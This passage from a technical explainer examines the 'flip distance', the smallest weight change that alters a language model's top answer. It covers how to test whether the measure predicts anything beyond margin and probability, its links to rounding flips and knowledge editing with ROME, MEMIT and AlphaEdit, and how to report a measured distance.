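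They also tested whether the score contains information that the output probabilities lack. After removing the part of the score that answer probability and entropy could predict, they used the remainder to detect errors. For the two models in this test, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six passage-question combinations. On TriviaQA it was 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as guessing.

The extra information is slightly useful overall and more useful among confident answers. The table shows the error rate for the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest probability, then the rate after using each measure to discard half of those answers.

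| Questions | Before discarding | Discarding the most fragile | Discarding the highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (passage) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA (passage) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

When Kim and colleagues added the score to a single rule for accepting or rejecting all answers, it made no difference.

### Reproducing an activation change with a weight change

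Switching off a head is also a weight change, because setting the weights that multiply its output to zero has exactly the same effect on every prompt. But the change is very large, since an average mask removes about five heads, so it is little help in finding the smallest change that would alter the answer.

Other activation changes have an equivalent weight change only under certain conditions. Suppose a weight matrix receives the vector $r$ at one position in the prompt. By the single-layer formula, the smallest weight change that adds $\delta$ to the matrix's output at that position has size $\|\delta\|/\|r\|$. If the matrix's output affects the answer only at that position, as is true of the last matrix before the final normalisation, the flip distance for the matrix equals the flip distance for its output divided by $\|r\|$.

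In earlier layers, the same matrix acts at every position, and later attention heads can pass on what changes at any of them. A weight change $\Delta W$ must then satisfy

$$\Delta W\,r_t = \delta_t \quad\text{for every position } t .$$

This is always possible if the input vectors $r_t$ are linearly independent, but it can require a larger change. For example, suppose two positions have inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first position's output should move. The weight change must then be 1.67 times as large as it would be without the second position. If two positions have identical inputs, no weight change can treat them differently. Wen and colleagues add noise to each occurrence of a word separately. Changing only the embedding table can't reproduce this noise exactly, because changing a word's row moves every occurrence in the same way.

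Even when an exact substitute exists, activation distance and weight distance can rank prompts differently, because the length of the matrix's input $r$ varies between prompts. If flipping one prompt's prediction takes an activation change of 0.5 and flipping another's takes 0.4, the second prompt is more fragile by activation distance. But if their inputs to the matrix have lengths 10 and 4, the weight distances are 0.05 and 0.10, so the first is more fragile by weight distance. Many matrices in a transformer receive normalised inputs, which limits this effect, but the second matrix in each feed-forward block usually doesn't.

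The last hidden state and the output weights can also give opposite rankings, even if the hidden state always has the same length, which is 50 in this example.

| Top answer and closest rival | Margin | Distance between output rows | Hidden-state distance | Output-weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big" and "large" | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.014 |
| "Canberra" and "Paris" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.028 |

The choice between "big" and "large" is harder to flip by moving the hidden state but easier to flip by changing the output weights. The two distances rank prompts in the same order when every prompt has the same two competing answers, such as yes and no, and the hidden states have equal length. Both distances are then proportional to the margin, so either can replace the other, but neither gives any information beyond the probabilities.

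Wen and colleagues roughly compared activation and weight disturbances in real models. They tested random embedding noise and TokUR, which adds random noise to some of the weights, on the same flawed responses. The 10% of sentences that TokUR scored highest included the first wrong sentence in 25% to 29% of responses, compared with 28% to 40% for embedding noise. The two disturbances therefore often pick out different sentences. The experiment compares changes in token probability, not how far the weights or activations must move before the top token changes.

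## Testing whether the measure predicts anything

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that computes the flip distance for individual prompts in a large language model. Among the nearest work, Evans and Tanner derive a formula for the exact smallest weight change, but they checked it on a small classifier and used only a linear approximation on Phi-2. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measure how far the hidden state, rather than the weights, must move to flip each token of an answer. *Beyond Confidence* also moves the hidden state. Dai and colleagues study weight changes but score each weight rather than each prompt.

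It is therefore still unknown whether the flip distance predicts anything useful about a language model. Studies of related quantities suggest how to test this and what results to expect.

### A fair test

The flip distance might predict which answers change when engineers round the weights, which facts are hard to edit, or which answers are wrong. A researcher should choose one of these outcomes before looking at any results, along with the norm, the required margin and which weights are allowed to change. These choices allow dozens of combinations, and the best of them will often seem to predict well by chance.

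The main difficulty is that the margin is part of the distance. To first order, $d = m/\|g\|$, so the distance can predict whatever the margin predicts even if the gradient contributes nothing. Taking logarithms separates the two:

$$\ln d = \ln m - \ln \|g\| .$$

The researcher can fit one model that predicts the outcome from $\ln m$ and the answer's probability, and another that also uses $\ln\|g\|$, then compare them on held-out prompts. If the flip distance is the right quantity, adding $\ln\|g\|$ should improve the predictions, and its coefficient should be about the same size as that of $\ln m$, with the opposite sign. If the distance comes from a search, $m/d$ replaces $\|g\|$.

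Dividing the margin by the gradient length can make predictions worse if the gradient length is irrelevant to the outcome. Two prompts with margins of 1 and 2 and gradient lengths of 10 and 40 have distances of 0.10 and 0.05. If the outcome depends only on the margin, the distance ranks them in the wrong order. The test also needs gradients from the earlier layers, because the output-layer distance is nearly proportional to the margin in most models and so adds little information beyond it.

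Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a similar test on image classifiers, but changed the images instead of the weights. They applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur. Their consistency score is high when the predicted label stays the same and the confidence barely changes. They tested whether the score helps separate right predictions from wrong ones when the network's ordinary confidence is already available.

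Their theory starts from an inequality. If a change moves the logits by $\Delta z$ and displaces the top label $a$, the original margin must satisfy

$$m \le |\Delta z_a| + \max_{j \ne a} |\Delta z_j| \le \sqrt2\,\|\Delta z\| .$$

Whether a prediction flips depends on its margin, which can be computed from the original output, and on how the logits move when the weights change. The consistency score can add information to the original output only if the logits of right and wrong predictions tend to move differently even when they start out the same.

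On ordinary images, the size of the movement and the label's stability added little to the margin in predicting whether the network was right. In each of 84 runs, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin and tested whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within a group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. Adding the movement and the label's stability to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003. The consistency score alone reached an AUROC of 0.819 on networks where only a new output layer was trained on the task. The top label's probability reached 0.876 on the same networks and needed one run per image instead of seven.

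Consistency did help when something had distorted the confidence. On one set of images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It also distinguished clean images from ones that an attacker had altered to make the network confidently wrong, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.37 for the top probability. But under noise, a predictor that combined consistency with confidence gained 0.13 when it had labelled examples of the same corruption, and only 0.002 when its examples were of other kinds. A test of the flip distance should therefore hold out whole types of prompt as well as individual prompts.

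Kalita and Singh also wrote down five predictions before running the attack experiments. One was that no consistency-type score would beat the top probability on clean images, but a score that averages the network's confidence over several altered copies of an image reached 0.939, against 0.920 for the top probability. Because they had written the prediction down, they could not easily present that result as expected.

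### Rounding and compression

If errors from rounding a model's weights behave like independent noise, then among prompts with equal margins, the top output should change more often for those with larger gradients. To test this, a researcher would compute each prompt's distance in the original model, round the stored weights, and record which top outputs change. No one has published distances for individual prompts, so this comparison has yet to appear.

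The closest measurements concern a different numerical disturbance. A language model can give different tokens for the same prompt depending on how many other prompts the hardware processes with it, even if the model always picks the most likely token. The stored weights stay the same, but the hardware adds numbers in a different order, which can change the result because the hardware rounds after each addition. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

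In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights. They computed 32,640 next-token predictions with each text processed alone, then recomputed them with the texts in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all among the 1,405 predictions whose top two logits differed by less than 0.05. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

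The margin clearly predicts these flips, but the gradient may add little. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance to the margin depended on the number format but varied only modestly with batch size, position in the text, the length of the hidden state and the other properties they tried. If every prompt's margin receives roughly the same disturbance, the margin contains nearly all the information available for predicting flips. However, they did not test the length of the margin's gradient, and rounding the stored weights may affect prompts less evenly than reordering the additions does.

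The number format had a large effect. BF16 keeps three fewer bits of precision than FP16, the other common 16-bit format, and the typical disturbance in BF16 was eight times as large. Over the same number of predictions, 320 flipped in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

Training can also change how often flips occur. Ordinary fine-tuning on text similar to the test text reduced flips by 22%, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty attribute to the model becoming more confident, with wider margins. They then added a penalty that applies whenever the top two logits are closer than a chosen gap. On maths word problems, the model trained with this penalty had 35% fewer flips than one with ordinary fine-tuning (128 instead of 197), but it was also less accurate (33.1% instead of 35.9%).

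The penalty made close calls rarer but did not make the remaining ones less likely to flip. The median gap at which flips occurred was still 0.125. The benefit was also limited to the subject of the training, since a model trained on maths problems did no better on programming problems. All the training experiments used models with about half a billion weights or fewer, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

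Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to predict which models would benefit from the penalty, using the ratio of numerical noise to the typical margin. Their preregistered predictions were correct for all six models, but they then found two more models with the same ratio, 0.67, and opposite outcomes. A flip distance that predicts rounding flips in a few models could likewise fail on others.

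Kalita and Singh's inequality holds regardless of what moves the logits, so it suggests an alternative to the flip distance that takes little compute. An engineer could round a model's weights, measure how far its logits move on a sample of prompts, and treat a new prompt as safe if its margin exceeds nearly all of those movements. On image classifiers, a rule of this kind with a permitted error rate of 5% certified 23% of the images as safe. Only 0.02% of all the images were both certified and flipped by one of the six changes. The sample prompts don't need to be labelled with correct answers, but the guarantee holds only if new prompts resemble them.

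The $\sqrt2$ form of the inequality would be far too cautious for a language model. If each of 50,257 logits moves by 0.01, the L2 norm of the movement is 2.24, so this form would require a margin of 3.17, even though no margin can change by more than 0.02. The first half of the inequality gives 0.02 because it uses only the top answer's movement and the largest movement among the other answers. For rounding, the flip distance is worth the extra computation only if it can certify more prompts than a rule like this one, or predict individual flips better.

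Pruning, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero. Arpit uses the same variance formula for pruning as for rounding, but a first-order distance is less likely to be accurate for such large changes.

### Knowledge editing

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a well-known method for editing facts, treats a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block as a memory. The subject of the fact produces an input vector $k$, which $W$ turns into an output vector $Wk$. ROME first searches for a vector $v^*$ that would lead the model to the new answer if it replaced $Wk$. It then changes the matrix so that it turns $k$ into $v^*$.

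With $v^*$ fixed, the second step is a smallest-change problem. If size means the L2 norm, the solution is Evans and Tanner's single-layer formula, with $k$ as the layer's input and $v^*-Wk$ as the required shift in its output. This change has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, describe ROME's version as a constrained least-squares problem. It minimises the disturbance to the matrix's outputs on other inputs instead of the L2 norm. If the columns of $K_0$ are those other inputs, the problem and its solution are

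$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta K_0\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ (W+\Delta)k = v^*, \qquad \Delta = \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}, \qquad C = K_0K_0^\top .$$

Suppose $k$ is (3, 4) and the output must move by a distance of 1. Suppose also that the two numbers in other inputs are uncorrelated, with average squares of 4 and 1. The smallest L2 change has size 0.200 and typically moves the outputs for other inputs by 0.29. The least-squares change has size 0.223 but typically moves those outputs by only 0.23.

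MEMIT, a related method that can make thousands of edits at once, turns the constraint into a penalty. Its objective adds the error on the new facts to a multiple of the disturbance to the old ones (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*). Like the penalised updates for linear models, a MEMIT update can therefore fail to reach the target vector.

The L2 norm of any edit that makes the new answer the top prediction is an upper bound on that answer's promotion distance, provided the distance allows the same weights to change. The edit can be larger than the promotion distance because the search for $v^*$ aims to make the new answer likely, which can take a larger change than barely putting it first, and because the edit minimises the disturbance to other inputs instead of its own L2 norm. Researchers who edit models could provide thousands of these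 upper bounds with little extra work by reporting the L2 norm of every successful edit.

Studies of which facts are hard to edit have measured how well the edits worked rather than how far the weights had to change. Ge and colleagues tested four editing methods on GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using 2,000 false statements per model. They measured difficulty by the new answer's probability after the edit. New answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable after it. This held for all 12 combinations of model and method, but the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64. In early tests, the original answer's probability did not correlate significantly with difficulty.

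Ge and colleagues also compared specific false claims, such as "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog", with more abstract ones, such as "a cat is a kind of plant". The models gave the abstract claims lower probability. On these claims, the correlation between the probabilities before and after editing reached 0.89 for ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large, but there was no correlation for MEMIT on GPT-J.

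The margin alone would produce these correlations, since an improbable answer has further to rise. If an edit raised every new answer's logit by the same amount, the answers that started lowest would still end lowest. The results therefore don't show whether some facts respond more than others to a weight change of a given size.

Pan and colleagues measured how often editing methods succeeded in changing facts in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The most successful method they tested was AlphaEdit, which changes a weight matrix only in ways that keep its outputs the same for a protected set of inputs. On the larger model, it succeeded for 88% of facts about famous subjects and 82% of facts about obscure ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent exposure during training made facts harder to change. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model represents famous subjects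 more clearly, which makes the relevant weights easier to find.

AlphaEdit also succeeded on 88% of facts the model did not know and 84% of facts it knew. This difference is hard to interpret, because Pan and colleagues define a fact as known if the model can already produce the target answer. If the target was already the top output, its promotion distance was zero before the edit.

*TangleScore* gives each fact a difficulty score and adjusts the strength of the edit to match. The score correlates strongly with how well an edit carries over to paraphrased and related prompts, which is again a measure of the edit's success.

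Success rates depend on how strong the edits are. If three facts have promotion distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a change of size 0.2 can succeed on only one of them, and a change of size 0.4 on two. For a more direct test, a researcher could strengthen each edit gradually and record its size when the new answer first becomes the model's top prediction, then check whether the estimated promotion distance predicts that size better than the margin does.

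### Side effects of small edits

An edit with a small norm can still affect other answers. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit about whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. When given the same question about Stephen Curry, the edited model generated the false answer that he had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still got perfect scores for success and for leaving other facts unchanged. Standard tests often check only the first token of an answer, so they can miss an error right after it.

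Gu and colleagues asked people to rate answers to 20 edited questions and to related questions on a scale from 0 to 5. After ROME edits, the average rating fell from 3.05 to 2.40 on the edited questions, from 2.80 to 2.10 on one set of related questions, and from 2.50 to 2.05 on another. ROME had a success rate of 91.6% in the same test.

After editing, a model's answers varied more across repeated samples and paraphrases in every combination of method, model and dataset. The increase was between 12% and 86% for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change the weights. Some of this increase may not come from changing the weights, because variation also grew by 16% to 79% with IKE, which only supplies the new fact in the prompt. A conflict between the new fact and what the model learned in training could increase variation however the fact is introduced.

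*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why small edits might do disproportionate harm. A layer's activations vary far more along some directions than others. If they typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, a shift of 0.1 is negligible along the first but ten times the normal variation along the second. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest variation was more than 100 million times the smallest.

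This ratio does not by itself show that an edit does harm, because Ren and colleagues don't assume that the low-variation directions matter to the model's answers. Their experiments give more direct evidence of harm. Editing methods that change the weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities, while a simple system that retrieves new facts as text did better in every condition they tested. So even when the promotion distance is short, replacing an answer may damage the model's other abilities.

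### Further training

Two prompts with the same flip distance can respond differently to further training. In a two-weight model with weights (1, 1), the prompts (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a flip distance of 1. An update of (−1.1, 0) flips the first prediction and has no effect on the second. When the update $\Delta$ is known, $g\cdot\Delta$ estimates the change in each margin. A test of the flip distance should therefore also try a simpler predictor, the change in each margin after a short trial run of the same training.

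Further training can also change how well a measure predicts correctness. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports how well 12 confidence scores ranked models' outputs by quality, before and after fine-tuning. It covers six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and maths), which gives 216 combinations. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The direction of the change could not be predicted from the original model. The flip distance might change in the same way, so anyone using it to detect errors should validate it again after each round of training.

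### Correctness

The flip distance depends on the weights and the prompt, not on whether the prediction is true. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, Canberra's flip distance in an existing model would stay the same. Any connection between flip distance and correctness must come from training. A misconception that appears thousands of times in the training text can have a larger flip distance than an obscure truth that appears twice.

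*Confident in a Confidence Score* gives an example of a wrong answer with high confidence. Before fine-tuning, a model answered correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. These scores are not flip distances, so they do not show how hard it would be to change either answer.

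Kalita and Singh found many stable errors in classifiers of retinal scans. One network was right about only 63% of the scans, but its labels stayed the same under 91% of the small image changes, or about 90% if we exclude rotation, which had no effect on these images. Part of the cause was that drusen, which are deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as any others. Kalita and Singh adjusted the logits of all the networks they trained on these scans to correct for the difference in frequency, and the average share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%.

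In language models, gradient norms added little to what probability already predicted on factual questions, and CCPS got its better results by combining many features. Kalita and Singh's AUROC of 0.515 at fixed margins also suggests that sensitivity adds little, though they studied images and input changes. Right answers may well have larger flip distances on average, because they tend to have larger margins. But there is so far little reason to expect that dividing the margin by the gradient's length would separate right answers from wrong ones better than the margin alone. The results with noisy and attacked images suggest that any exceptions may be found among prompts where something has inflated the model's confidence.

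### Reporting a measured distance

A flip distance of 0.014 is hard to interpret without knowing the choices made in measuring it. The table gives a complete report for an invented case in which the top answer leads the second-ranked answer by 1.39.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact released weights, since rescaling them can change the distance without changing any output |
| Prompt and target | "The capital of Australia is"; any next token other than "Canberra" |
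| Required margin γ | 0.01 |
| Weights that may change | All weight matrices, with separate input and output matrices |
| Norm | L2, with no scaling by layer |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit, one prompt at a time |
| Search method | Repeated first-order steps against 20 rivals from three starting points, one of which failed |
| First-order estimate | 0.0140 |
| Upper bound | 0.0142, the smallest change that worked |
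| Proven lower bound | None |
| Effect on other prompts | Top output changed on 3 of 1,000 |

The required margin must be larger than the numerical noise. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that processing prompts together in a batch changed 99.9% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's margins by at most 0.375 in BF16 and 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic. Batching is therefore very unlikely to overturn a new top answer's lead of 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, but it could in BF16.

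If a search produces only an upper bound, the report should label it as an upper bound. When the target is a particular answer, the report should include that answer and its promotion distance.

The other prompts should include paraphrases, related facts and unrelated text, and the researcher should compare complete answers as well as first tokens. Two weight changes can both have size 0.0142 even though one changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" and little else, while the other makes the model answer "Sydney" to every question.
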